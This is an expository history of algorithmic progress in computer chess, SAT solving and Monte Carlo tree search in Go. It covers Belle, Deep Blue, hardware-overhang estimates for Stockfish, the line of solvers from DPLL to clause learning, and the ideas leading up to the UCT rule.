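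Designers needed to know how much better a program plays when it searches one turn deeper to judge whether faster hardware was worth building. Thompson studied this with Belle by increasing the search depth one turn at a time and measuring the gain in rating points. He later described the gains as flattening out. A commenter on *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) doubts that description and suggests he may have mistaken steadily diminishing returns for a limit.

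The post itself measures a similar relationship for Stockfish 8, a much later program. The program played against a copy with half as much time, and the halving was then repeated. The starting rating came from a public list of results between many programs.

| Positions searched per move | Estimated rating | Points lost at the last halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | – |
| 8.7 million | 3288 | 14 |
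| 1.1 million | 3205 | 35 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 175 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 277 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

The individual steps are noisy, but extra search clearly helps far more when the program is doing little of it. At the bottom of the table, doubling the search adds hundreds of points. This may help explain why exhaustive search looked so poor on early computers and improved so much afterwards. However, the curve for Stockfish may not apply to Belle, and a commenter's data for another modern program, Houdini 3, look quite different.

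In 1980 Belle and Chaos tied for first place at the world championship in Linz. Belle searched deeply with special hardware, while Chaos was one of the few selective programs left. Belle won the playoff convincingly. Marsland calls this perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of chess knowledge. A single playoff between two different machines cannot prove that, but other programmers were reaching the same conclusion from their own work. Cray Blitz began as a selective program. Its programmers found that the time saved by discarding moves was often not worth the risk, and they switched to full-width search when they got a faster computer. It won the world championship in 1983.

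Full-width search was the usual choice among chess programmers by about 1980, thirty years after Shannon described it and seven years after Chess 4.0. Marsland wrote in 1991 that many AI researchers outside computer chess still did not readily accept that deeper search could make up for missing knowledge.

At a conference panel in 1984, even the specialists disagreed about when, or whether, a computer would become the unassailed expert on chess. Newborn said it would happen within five years. Tony Scherzer and Bob Hyatt expected it around the end of the century, and Thompson thought it would happen eventually. Marsland answered "never, or not until the limits on human skill are known".

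### Deep Blue

Belle earned a US master rating in 1983. In 1989 Deep Thought, which people compared to "Belle on a chip", won a $10,000 prize as the first program to reach a US rating of 2500, the level at which a player can hope to become a grandmaster. In May 1997 its successor at IBM, Deep Blue, narrowly beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, about thirty years later than Herbert Simon had forecast.

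According to Ensmenger, Deep Blue had 30 processors, each with 16 custom chess chips, and could evaluate 200 million positions per second. That is 40,000 times Belle's speed in 1978. He gives its average search depth as six to eight moves in one place and 17 to 18 turns in another. If a move means a turn by each side, the first figure is equivalent to 12 to 16 turns, still slightly below the second.

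The match did not show that computers had overtaken the best humans in general. Deep Blue could have won without having a higher rating than Kasparov, as AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out. On the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, a program first passed the highest human rating in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 and Kasparov 2851.

### Whether chess taught researchers anything about intelligence

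Ensmenger argues that pursuing tournament victories distracted AI researchers from more general and productive work. In a minimax program, only the evaluation function requires much knowledge of chess, and the rest is mechanical. Programmers kept improving the mechanical parts, but he says they produced no new theory of human thought or of computation. He quotes McCarthy, who wrote in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race: "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

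Marsland had already argued in 1991 that chess had led researchers to accept, reluctantly, that brute force was an essential part of intelligent systems, and had encouraged them to use search in planning and problem-solving. Chess also gave them a public testing ground for search methods, with well-established standards for measuring progress.

McCarthy's complaint is fair if the purpose of computer chess was to explain how people think. Newell, Shaw and Simon had wanted such an explanation in 1958, and Deep Blue did not provide one. But the match showed that a machine could play chess at this level without selecting moves as a human does, which many people had believed impossible. Ensmenger quotes Douglas Hofstadter, who was disappointed but accepted in 1996 that a machine can bypass deep thinking in chess, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings.

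Ensmenger's claim that the method was hard to use outside chess is better supported. When he wrote, Go programs were still no better than advanced amateurs, and their progress depended on a different kind of search, Monte Carlo tree search. Chess programmers have since brought back some selection. The Chess Programming Wiki describes most of today's programs as closer to type A, with some features of type B.

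### Modern programs on old computers

Deep Blue needed a supercomputer, but later programs play better with far less computation. A computer from before 1997 might therefore have played at champion level with the right program. Some researchers use the term "hardware overhang" for this situation, in which the machines are already powerful enough but the algorithms are missing.

*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) tests the idea with Stockfish 8. It simulates 10,000 matches against slowed-down copies and older programs, and converts the amount of search into equivalent speeds on historical processors. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at a speed equivalent to a 486 home computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue's win.

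The 2021 follow-up used measured Stockfish speeds instead of general processor ratings and moved the date to 1997. Ordinary programs on home computers only reached that level in about 2006, so the overhang was still roughly ten years. But the follow-up's figures could support an earlier date. It lists a 1995 Pentium at 6,200 positions per second, or about 140,000 positions in the 22.5 seconds per move used to set the baseline. That is enough for a rating near 2977 in the table above, so the estimate is uncertain by at least a few years.

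Hobbyists have suggested even earlier dates. In the discussion *what is the oldest hardware when engines at GM level?* (lkaufman, 2020), one participant estimated that Stockfish 11 on a 386 could compete with grandmasters rated 2650 to 2700, given long games and a good opening library. Lkaufman replied that Rexchess, a program of the time, was already at grandmaster level in blitz around 1990 on a 25 MHz computer. This is a recollection of a program running on hardware of the time, but programs had long done better against people in blitz than in slower games.

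Zhukov (2025), in *The future of computer chess*, passed on an even bolder estimate for Stockfish 17.1. It was based on a report that someone had run the older Stockfish 6 on a 386 at about 1,000 positions per second. Stockfish 17.1 searches more slowly, so it was estimated to reach about 350 positions per second and still play at a rating above 3000. Nobody had run Stockfish 17.1 on a 386, and the estimate did not account for whether it would fit on one.

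Memory is the most obvious problem with these comparisons. *Measuring hardware overhang* gave Stockfish a gigabyte, and acknowledged that this was almost unheard of on a 486. In the discussion *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, one participant put the usual amount at 4 to 8 megabytes. Zenmastur (2020), another participant, recalled owning a computer that may have had 64, and thought an unusually well-equipped machine of the period could have met the hardware requirements.

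The shortage may not matter much for older versions of Stockfish. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) puts the effect of a larger transposition table at only a few rating points. Since version 12, however, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a neural network that takes up megabytes by itself. In the discussion where Zhukov posted, the programmer Chris Whittington objected that much of what looks like better software became possible only because computers got faster and gained memory. Another programmer answered that he had barely managed to fit a network of this type into 320 kilobytes.

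The same 2021 post compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021, to estimate how much of the progress came from hardware and how much from software. Good home computers became about eight times faster between those years, but the older version needed about 32 times as much computation to match the newer one. The author attributes 30 to 50 per cent of the improvement in ratings to hardware and the rest to software. The range is wide because the gap between the versions is 631 rating points when Stockfish plays itself but only 379 on a list that includes many other programs. All the test games were very fast, at 30 seconds or less.

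That discrepancy affects the estimates for old hardware too. If matches between copies of Stockfish exaggerate differences in strength, a slowed-down copy is stronger than its estimated rating, so a still older computer might have been enough. But the ratings come mainly from games between programs, and it is uncertain how well they predict results against a human champion.

Modern programmers also have an advantage that the simulations leave out. They test each change to Stockfish by having it play many fast games, which takes a great deal of computing power. A programmer with a 486 could not have tested ideas on anything like that scale. Even if the machine was fast enough to run a champion-level program, its owner would have had much less chance of working out how to write one.

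## Solvers for logical satisfiability, 1960 to the 2020s

Better software also changed what computers could do with logical satisfiability, the problem of setting yes-or-no variables so that every condition on a list holds. Johnson (1999), in *Separating Insolvable and Difficult*, explained the problem to newspaper readers using the example of casting a play. The director has to cast either Alvarez or Cohen. Alvarez refuses to appear with Cohen and insists on having Davenport in the cast. The producer insists on Branislavsky, who refuses to appear with Alvarez or Davenport. Casting Branislavsky therefore rules out Alvarez and Davenport, so the director must cast Cohen, and the two of them meet every condition.

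SAT solvers, the programs for such problems, take each condition as a clause, which is a list of variables, any of which can have "not" in front. A clause holds if at least one entry is true. Alvarez's refusal to appear with Cohen becomes "not Alvarez, or not Cohen". There are only 16 possible casts with four actors, but a hundred variables have about 10^30 combinations, which would take a computer 40 trillion years to try at a billion a second.

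### A theorem about the worst case

In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that satisfiability is NP-complete, and Leonid Levin proved it independently. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one is hard. "Quickly" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it, so a quick method for all satisfiability problems would also give quick methods for many scheduling, routing and packing problems. Vardi (2014) noted that answering the P versus NP question means showing whether such a method exists. Most computer scientists expect that it doesn't.

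Satisfiability therefore became the standard example of an intractable problem. Selman, Levesque and Mitchell (1992), in *A New Method for Solving Hard Satisfiability Problems*, wrote that people traditionally took NP-hardness (being at least as hard as everything in NP) as the barrier between what computers can realistically solve and what they can't. But Mitchell et al. (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, reported that AI researchers disagreed fundamentally about what NP-hardness implied. One side held that even small increases in problem size would defeat any algorithm, so users would have to give something up.

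### A by-product of theorem proving

The main search method was already a decade old when Cook published his proof. Its inventors, Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam, had wanted to spend a summer on a famous question about polynomial equations. Davis (2007) recalls in *SAT* that they didn't think anyone would pay for that, so they proposed work on theorem proving instead. The National Security Agency funded it on condition that they work only on satisfiability and not mention the agency in their report. Their 1958 report contained all the rules of the later algorithms. They "hastily concocted" the journal paper from some of that work, mainly because they had promised their next sponsor something on theorem proving.

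Davis and Putnam's *A Computing Procedure for Quantification Theory* treated satisfiability as one step in proving theorems stated with "all" and "some". Their procedure assumes that the theorem is false and keeps writing out specific consequences of that assumption. At intervals it tests whether these consequences can all be true together. If they can't, the theorem holds. An earlier program by Gilmore had run for 21 minutes on one formula without a result, while Davis and Putnam worked it out by hand in 30 minutes. They claimed that their method "does not ordinarily lead to exponentiation".

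The 1960 method eliminates one variable at a time. It combines each clause that contains the variable with each clause that contains its negation, an operation called resolution. For example, "A or B" and "not A, or C" combine to give "B or C". The number of steps grows in proportion to the number of variables, but the clauses can multiply. If ten clauses contain a variable and another ten contain its negation, up to 100 new clauses replace those 20. When two students, George Logemann and Donald Loveland, programmed the method on an IBM 704, it ran out of memory.

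They and Davis replaced elimination with a splitting rule, which gave the Davis-Putnam-Logemann-Loveland algorithm, or DPLL:

1. If all entries but one in a clause are false, make the last one true. Repeat until no such clause is left. (This is unit propagation.)
2. If a variable appears only with "not", or only without it, set it so that those clauses hold.
3. Otherwise pick a variable and try one value, saving the other for later. If a clause fails, return to the most recent saved alternative.

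The program wrote the saved alternatives to tape, so its main memory had to hold only one branch at a time.

In 1962 Davis, Logemann and Loveland reported in *A Machine Program for Theorem-Proving* that the new program proved Gilmore's formula in under two minutes. They had also hoped it would prove mathematically interesting theorems, but called those results "somewhat disappointing". For example, it failed to prove an elementary theorem about groups, that a left inverse is also a right inverse, because the proof needed at least 3,003 lines and the program had room for about 1,300.

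Davis and his colleagues concluded that progress would come from generating fewer irrelevant lines, so they looked to improve the part of the program that wrote out consequences rather than the satisfiability test. They suspected that the choice of variable in step 3 might be "quite critical" to the running time, but their program took the first variable in its table, and they tested no alternative. Choosing that variable well later became one of the main ways to speed up a solver.

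### GSAT

Selman, Levesque and Mitchell gave up systematic search. Their program, GSAT, starts by giving every variable a random value. It then repeatedly flips the variable whose change leaves the most clauses true, until every clause holds or it reaches a limit. If it reaches the limit without a solution, it starts again from new random values. In 1992 they reported that GSAT solved hard random formulas ten times as large as traditional methods could handle.

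Selman and Kautz (1993) reported in *An Empirical Study of Greedy Local Search for Satisfiability Testing* that the best backtracking programs took about an hour on a workstation to solve hard random formulas with 350 variables, and could not handle 450. GSAT, with some random moves added, solved formulas with 1,500 variables in under an hour.

Local search was a familiar way of finding approximate answers, but its users normally stopped as soon as no change brought an improvement. Selman and Kautz found that stopping then would have been a mistake with GSAT. In a typical run with 100 variables and 430 clauses, GSAT made nearly all its visible progress in the first 5 per cent of the search. It spent the rest moving among equally good combinations of values, with a few clauses still false, until it found a change that left fewer clauses false.

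GSAT had two serious limits. It could find a solution but couldn't prove that none existed, because a failed run might only mean bad luck. It also did badly on some problems with a regular structure. Matthew Ginsberg and Ari Jónsson supplied a graph-colouring problem with 200 variables that GSAT failed to solve in 1,000 tries of 1,000 flips each, although their own backtracking method solved such problems easily. Selman and Kautz then changed GSAT to give more weight to clauses still false at the end of a try, and 80 of 1,000 tries succeeded.

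GSAT's success showed that local search could solve some problems too large for backtracking programs, though not that satisfiability was easy in general. In *The Search for Satisfaction*, Gent and Walsh (1999) list the new local search procedures among the causes of the rapid growth in satisfiability research in the 1990s.

### Learning from a conflict

The larger advance came from the systematic solvers. When DPLL reaches a contradiction, it backtracks without recording the cause, so it may reach the same contradiction again in another branch. GRASP, which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in 1996, identifies the cause and records it as a new clause, a method called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL).

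A formula with six variables is enough to show how it works:

1. not A, or not D, or E
2. not A, or not E, or F
3. not E, or not F
4. D, or E
5. B, or C
6. not B, or not C
7. A, or not D

Suppose the solver tries the variables in alphabetical order, starting with "true".

| Step | Solver's choice | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | A true | nothing yet |
| Decision and propagation | B true | clause 6 makes C false |
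| Decision, propagation and conflict | D true | clause 1 makes E true, clause 2 makes F true, clause 3 fails |

The solver finds the cause by working backwards from clause 3, which failed because E and F were both true. Clause 2 made F true because A and E were true. Combining clauses 2 and 3 by resolution removes F and leaves "not A, or not E", which the solver adds as clause 8.

B and C do not appear in clause 8, so changing them cannot help. The solver undoes the decisions on D and B together and returns to the point where only A was set, a step called a backjump. With A true, clause 8 now makes E false, clause 1 makes D false, and clause 4 fails. A is the only decision in place, and the same kind of analysis gives the clause "not A", which makes A false permanently. Clause 7 then makes D false, clause 4 makes E true and clause 3 makes F false. After the solver chooses B true again and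 clause 6 makes C false, every clause holds.

If DPLL tried the variables in the same order, it would back up from D true to D false, fail again, switch B to false, and then fail twice more for the same reasons. It would hit four conflicts, compared with two for the learning solver. With ten independent pairs like B and C between A and D, DPLL would hit 2,048 conflicts and the learning solver would still hit two. For some problems, according to *Refutation by Randomised General Resolution*, the shortest proof by general resolution is exponentially smaller than any DPLL can produce.

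Resolution had filled the IBM 704's memory because Davis and Putnam's procedure applied it to every pair of clauses in which one contained a variable and the other its negation. GRASP used resolution only to explain a conflict that had just occurred. Learned clauses still accumulate, so modern solvers regularly delete the ones that look least useful.

Chaff, from 2001, made each step faster. A clause can force a value only when all its entries but one are false, so Chaff watches two entries in each clause and rechecks the clause only when one of them becomes false. It does not have to restore these records when it backtracks. It also gives priority to branching on variables from recent conflicts, so it tends to keep working on the part of the problem where conflicts are arising.

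Other programmers took a few years to adopt the CDCL design. In the 2002 solver competition, only four of the 19 entries used it. But Kautz and Selman wrote in 2003 that solvers were already in routine use on hardware-verification problems with up to a million variables.

### Circuits, plans and Pythagorean triples

Hardware engineers use solvers to look for design faults. They give each wire in a circuit one variable per clock tick, for a fixed number of ticks, and write clauses that describe the logic gates. They then add the condition that a particular fault occurs, such as two devices using the same line at once. A solution is a sequence of signals that triggers the fault. If there is no solution, the circuit can't fail in that way within that number of ticks.

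Similarly, in planning, a variable might stand for "block 1 is on block 2 at time 3", and the clauses state which moves are possible. Selman and Kautz pointed out that an almost correct solution is of little use in planning, because it describes a plan with a "magical" move in which a block suddenly changes place. In *Satisfiability Solvers* (2008), Gomes, Kautz and colleagues also list chip testing, software verification, scheduling and problems in algebra as uses. They note that every known algorithm still takes exponential time in the worst case.

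By 1999, programs based on Davis and Putnam's work had also settled open questions in mathematics, a use closer to what the inventors had hoped for. The most famous later example concerns Pythagorean triples, whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 for which a² + b² = c². Ronald Graham had offered a prize for finding out whether the positive whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple.

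This can be written as a satisfiability problem in which each number has a variable that is true if the number belongs to the first group. Each triple needs two clauses, one to stop all three variables being true and one to stop all three being false. The division is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but not up to 7,825. There are more than 10^2,355 ways of dividing that many numbers, so no computer could have tried them all.

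Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that the whole numbers from 1 to 7825 cannot be divided into two sets so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple (a² + b² = c²). The proof took about two days on a cluster with 800 processor cores. In cube-and-conquer, one kind of solver looks ahead to choose where to split a problem into a very large number of smaller ones, and a clause-learning solver finishes each of them.

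Anyone can check a solution by reading the clauses, but a claim that no solution exists needs a proof. Solvers can write one out as they run, and a separate program can check it line by line. Heule and colleagues produced and verified a proof of almost 200 terabytes. They also published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes, from which others can reconstruct the proof. No person could read the full proof, so confidence in the result depends on the encoding and the checking program.

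### Old solvers on a new computer, and new solvers on an old one

Computers also became much faster between GRASP and the solvers of the 2010s. Tests of modern chess programs on old hardware relied mostly on simulation, but for *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) borrowed old machines from friends and colleagues. They ran three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer, and three dating from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 Pentium III.

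The Pentium ran at 467 megahertz and had 1.5 gigabytes of memory. The new machine had 128 gigabytes of memory and Xeon processors running at up to 3 gigahertz. Each solver could use only 512 megabytes of memory on either machine. The test set contained 200 problems from various sources, and a solver had 900 seconds for each, the usual limit in competitions. The table shows how many problems each solver finished.

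| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Average of the old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| Average of the new solvers | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, compared with 80 for old solvers on the new computer. The two teams tied at 124 when counting every problem solved by at least one of a team's three solvers. Fichte and colleagues declared no clear winner but saw a slight advantage for the new software, and they concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

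Giving software and hardware fixed shares of the credit is misleading, because their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Starting from old solvers on the old computer, new software alone solves an average of 41 more problems, and new hardware alone adds 27. Using both adds 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. MapleSat19 may help explain why. It won a major competition in 2019 and did best on the new computer, but barely beat Grasp on the old one. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but suspected that its data structures and tuning suited modern hardware. Grasp gained almost nothing from twenty years of hardware improvements.

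Fichte and colleagues warned that the results might not carry over to other problems or solvers. They left out some old solvers that no longer ran, did not check that the solvers' answers were correct, and excluded parallel solvers because the old hardware could not run them properly. They also avoided many recent competition problems because these were too large for the old computer, which may have hidden some of the new solvers' strength. However, developers had often used this set of problems to tune their solvers, which may have made the new solvers look stronger than they are.

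The comparison also leaves out the biggest change, the introduction of clause learning, because all six solvers already use it. To measure that change, Fichte and colleagues ran several solvers that Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style, without special hardware tricks. On the 2019 computer, his plain DPLL solver finished four problems and his clause-learning solver finished 98. Even on the 1999 computer, the clause-learning solver finished 31.

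Preprocessing, which simplifies a formula before the search begins, raised the DPLL solver's total on the new computer from four to 45, more than clause learning achieved on the old one. One common form is a limited version of the variable elimination that Davis and his colleagues had dropped in 1962.

These results suggest that people had some reason to doubt DPLL for forty years, since without later additions it remained weak even on a modern computer. Routine industrial use came about four decades after the 1960 paper, but about seven years after GRASP. The seven-year lag better measures how long specialists took to accept a method that already worked.

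### Why the theory did not settle the matter

If satisfiability has no quick general method, every solver will be slow on some formulas, but not necessarily on those from circuit design. Engineers build circuits out of repeated parts with mostly local connections, and many researchers believe that solvers exploit this kind of hidden structure, though it has proved hard to define exactly. Some measures of it correlate well with running time, but they don't guarantee that a solver will be fast. Fichte and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there was still no good theoretical understanding of the practical effects.

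The difficulty of a random formula depends heavily on the number of clauses per variable. When each clause contains three variables picked at random, a solver soon finds a solution if there are few clauses per variable, because solutions are plentiful, and soon finds a contradiction if there are many. The hardest formulas lie in between, at about 4.3 clauses per variable, where roughly half have a solution. *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF* describes experiments with DPLL-type programs in which the work rose sharply at this threshold and then fell quickly.

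A solver could therefore look good or bad on random formulas depending on how many clauses the researcher chose. Near the threshold, systematic solvers in 1993 could handle only a few hundred variables, and such formulas are still hard for them. Since solvers can handle circuits with a million variables, the number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty.

Some small formulas with a very regular structure are also hard. Suppose ten pigeons must each have their own hole, but there are only nine holes. Expressing this as a formula takes 90 variables and 415 clauses. A person can see that it is impossible by counting, but a standard clause-learning solver can use only resolution. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that every resolution proof for this family of problems grows exponentially with the number of pigeons, so better rules for choosing variables or backing up cannot avoid that growth.

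Problems about parity, whether a sum is odd or even, can be just as hard. Fichte and colleagues ran Glucose on 241 problems from a challenge held in 1992 and 1993. It solved 225, most in less than a second, but five large parity problems were among those it could not finish in 15 minutes. Some newer solvers add other kinds of reasoning for such cases. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for simultaneous equations, can handle many parity conditions, and cutting planes, which work with inequalities, can do the counting that the pigeon problem requires.

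## Random playouts and tree search in Go, 1987 to 2017

GSAT's partly random search solved satisfiability problems that were too large for systematic methods. In the board game Go, programmers instead used random moves to judge how good a position was. The idea dates from 1987, but for more than a decade the Go programs that used it were weak. In 2006 programmers found a good way to combine it with a game tree, and within a few years every leading Go program used the combination. In 2016 a program that added neural networks beat one of the best players in the world.

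### Why chess methods failed in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19, though beginners often start on 9 by 9. Stones never move, but a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan. Each rank of difference is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player has on the board from the start.

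The full board offers up to 361 legal moves, so a full-width search cannot look far ahead. Coulom points out in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that small-board Go has fewer legal positions than chess and a similar number of moves per position. Chess methods still couldn't produce a small-board program that beat experienced players, so the number of moves was not the only obstacle.

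Programmers had no good evaluation function for Go. A chess program can get a usable estimate by adding up the pieces, but in Go all stones are alike, and the value of a position depends on which groups will survive, which may not become clear for another 50 or 100 moves. Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go*, describe counts of material and available moves as "next to worthless" in Go. Programs also couldn't follow Shannon's advice to keep searching until the position settled, because most Go positions stay unsettled even when no capture is available.

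Programmers therefore tried to write down what good players know. Their programs stored thousands of patterns, divided the board into regions and searched each region separately. Bruno Bouzy, who wrote one such program, Indigo, lists the drawbacks in his lecture slides, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search (MCTS) for Computer Go*. The regions affect one another, the stored knowledge has gaps, and the program is hard to maintain. According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, the winner of the 1994 world championship for Go programs lost all three games to young players despite a 15-stone handicap. In 1998 very strong players could give programs 25 to 30 stones and still win.

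### Scoring a position by playing it out

A playout is a game continued to its end with random or near-random moves. Finished games are easy to score, so a program can evaluate a position by averaging the results of many playouts from it. *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) gives an example in which random games end in a win 73 per cent of the time after move A and 54 per cent after move B, so the program prefers A. From an even position, the typical error in the estimated win rate is 5 percentage points with 100 playouts and half a percentage point with 10,000.

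Programmers already used random sampling, known as the Monte Carlo method, in backgammon, poker and Scrabble, where dice or hidden cards and tiles make chance part of the game. Go has no chance or hidden information. Random players constantly make bad moves, and a single bad move in Go can lose a large group.

Averages can also be badly misleading. Suppose Black makes a move to which White has 20 replies, one that wins for White and 19 that lose. Black's move loses against a competent opponent, but if White replies at random, Black wins 95 per cent of the time. Running more playouts would only give a more precise estimate of that 95 per cent.

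Gelly and Silver tentatively suggest that random playouts work because they cover many possible futures and so reflect the position's uncertainty. A program that predicts a single line of play is badly wrong if that prediction fails.

### An Othello experiment and a physicist's Go program

Bruce Abramson proposed in his doctoral thesis, *The Expected-Outcome Model of Two-Player Games* (1987), that the right value for a position is the average result of random play from it:

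expected outcome = sum, over all possible endings, of (value of the ending × probability that random play reaches it)

In *A Model of Two-Player Evaluation Functions*, Abramson and Korf (1987) first tested this idea on games small enough to calculate the average result of random play exactly. Choosing the move with the best expected outcome led to about one-sixth as many errors as a well-known evaluation function in tic-tac-toe, and about a third as many in small versions of Othello.

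For full-size Othello, they estimated the average by sampling up to 1,024 endings. The sampling program beat a standard evaluation function 48–2, with neither player looking ahead, but it often took as long as an hour per move, while its opponent never took more than two seconds. They also used the samples to fit the weights of a fast evaluation function, which then played about as well as one with weights chosen by an expert.

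Abramson and Korf called the sampling results "woefully inadequate" as a demonstration of the world's best Othello evaluator. They thought it unreasonable to expect a first attempt to match 35 years of research, and left open whether the new model would replace minimax or supplement it. Abramson was more confident in 1990, when he concluded that the model was "precise, accurate, easily estimable, efficiently calculable, and domain-independent" (quoted in Bouzy and Helmstetter, *Developments on Monte Carlo Go*).

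Bernd Brügmann, a physicist in Munich, brought playouts to Go. He said he wanted to have fun and to find out how little Go knowledge a program needs to play reasonably well. *Monte Carlo Go* (Brügmann, 1993) describes his program Gobble, which is based on simulated annealing. This optimisation method makes random changes to a candidate solution and accepts some that make it worse, but fewer as the search goes on, much as atoms settle into place when a metal cools slowly.

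Gobble kept a list of moves for each player, sorted by how well games containing each move had turned out. In a playout, both sides played the moves in list order, with some random swaps that became rarer as the search went on. Gobble credited each playout's result to every move in it, as if that move had been played first. This shortcut, now called "all moves as first", gets far more information out of each playout, but ignores that a move can be good early and useless later.

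Gobble was programmed with only the rules and an instruction not to fill in its own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive. On an empty 9-by-9 board, 10,000 playouts were enough to show that the centre is worth more than the edge. The average result was 5.2 points when Black was first to take the centre point, compared with 0.9 to 2.1 for the four corners.

Brügmann put Gobble's strength at about 25 kyu on the small board, better than a human beginner but still very weak. The basic version needed three handicap stones to have a chance against an old public version of Many Faces of Go, one of the leading traditional programs. He admitted that the idea "may sound ridiculous" and called simulated annealing "certainly not a magic wand", but thought it could well become a standard tool for Go programmers.

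He also saw that the program could be improved by storing, instead of one average per move, the average for a move after a particular earlier move, then after two earlier moves, and so on. In the limit this would amount to a complete tree search. He postponed it because more detailed statistics need more games, and his computer could play only a few hundred per move.

### Ten thousand games a second

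Ten years later Bouzy and Bernard Helmstetter had much faster computers, and their programs Olga and Oleg ran 7,000 and 10,000 random small-board games a second on a 2-gigahertz machine. The basic design, simpler than Gobble's, was to try each legal move, play random games from the resulting position, and choose the move with the best average score. Olga stopped testing moves that had fallen clearly behind. Oleg used Brügmann's all-moves-as-first shortcut and, in its standard form, made moves with good averages more likely in its playouts. Bouzy and Helmstetter dropped simulated annealing because it added no significant strength.

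On the small board, Olga and Oleg performed about as well as Indigo, which contained far more Go knowledge. They lost to GNU Go, a free traditional program, by more than 30 points on average. On the full board, Oleg lost seven games to GNU Go by an average of 83 points.

Playing more random games soon stopped helping much. A version of Oleg using 1,000 games per decision lost to one using 10,000 by 12.7 points on average. Raising the number to 100,000 gained only another 3.2 points.

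Bouzy and Helmstetter also tried looking one turn further ahead. They ran playouts after each pair of a move and a reply, and scored each move by the opponent's best reply, as in minimax. They expected this to help, but the deeper versions of both programs did slightly worse, by 2.1 and 2.4 points. Olga's test was not quite fair, because only its deeper version used the all-moves-as-first shortcut, which by itself lowered Olga's score by about four points. Oleg used the shortcut in both versions, and its deeper version still did worse.

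They blamed statistical noise. If 11 moves are equally good and each estimate has a typical error of one point, the highest estimate will be about 1.6 points too high on average, because the program has picked the luckiest one. Minimax picks the highest or lowest estimate at every level, so the errors build up.

Bouzy and Helmstetter believed that faster computers would make the approach promising, but they also wrote that "global tree search is not possible in go". They planned to add tactics and Go knowledge. Bouzy added Go knowledge the same year by making the playouts favour captures and good local shapes. This version beat the purely random one in 68 per cent of games on the small board and 98 per cent on the full board.

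### Growing the tree one playout at a time

Rémi Coulom's 2006 program Crazy Stone combined playouts with a tree search that spent more playouts on moves that looked promising. It stored positions near the start of the search as a tree and added new ones as the playouts reached them. For each position, it recorded the number of playouts that had passed through it and their results. Once a position had enough playouts, the program selected moves there with probabilities based on the estimated chance that each was better than the move that currently looked best. It rarely selected moves that looked weak, but their probability never fell to zero.

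Earlier selective methods permanently discarded moves after a few poor results. This was dangerous in Go, where a move may look bad until the search finds a strong follow-up. Crazy Stone avoided the danger because it could return to such a move later.

Coulom also measured the problem that had made the two-turn search fail. He tested ways of passing results up the tree by comparing their estimates with the value that Crazy Stone's own method gave after twice as many playouts. After 128 playouts, the best move's value was 37 points too high on average, on a board with only 81 points, while the plain average of all results was about three points too low. After 262,144 playouts, the best move's value was a quarter of a point too high and more accurate than the plain average. Crazy Stone therefore started near the average and gradually shifted towards the value of the best or most-tried move.

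Crazy Stone won an online tournament for small-board programs ahead of eight others, although Coulom thought luck was probably one of the main reasons. In longer matches, which measured its strength better, it won 61 per cent of 100 games against Indigo, and 25, 32 and 36 per cent against GNU Go with 4, 8 and 16 minutes per game. It was still weaker than GNU Go, but its win rate rose with more time.

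The combination was not completely new either. Coulom said his method was similar to one by Chang, Fu and Marcus for planning under uncertainty, and he credited his improvement mainly to the way he passed results up the tree. He did not expect the method to work unchanged on the full board, where he wrote that global tree search "does not seem reasonable", and he suggested searching over higher-level tactical goals instead.

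### The UCT rule

In the same year, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a simpler rule in *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning*. They treated each position as a row of slot machines, one for each legal move. A gambler wants to play the machine that pays best, but has to try the others to find out which one that is. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer had published a rule for this problem in 2002, and Kocsis and Szepesvári applied it at every position in the tree. They named the result UCT, for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees".

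A program that uses UCT repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the tree by choosing the move with the highest score at each turn, until the line leaves the tree.
2. Add the new position to the tree.
3. Finish the game with a playout.
4. Update the number of visits and the average result for every position on the path.

The score of move j is:

score = mean result of j + c × √(ln n / n_j)

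Here n is the number of visits to the position, n_j is the number of times the program has tried move j there, and c controls how much the program explores. At the opponent's turns, the mean counts the opponent's wins. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks when the program tries move j and grows slowly when it tries other moves.

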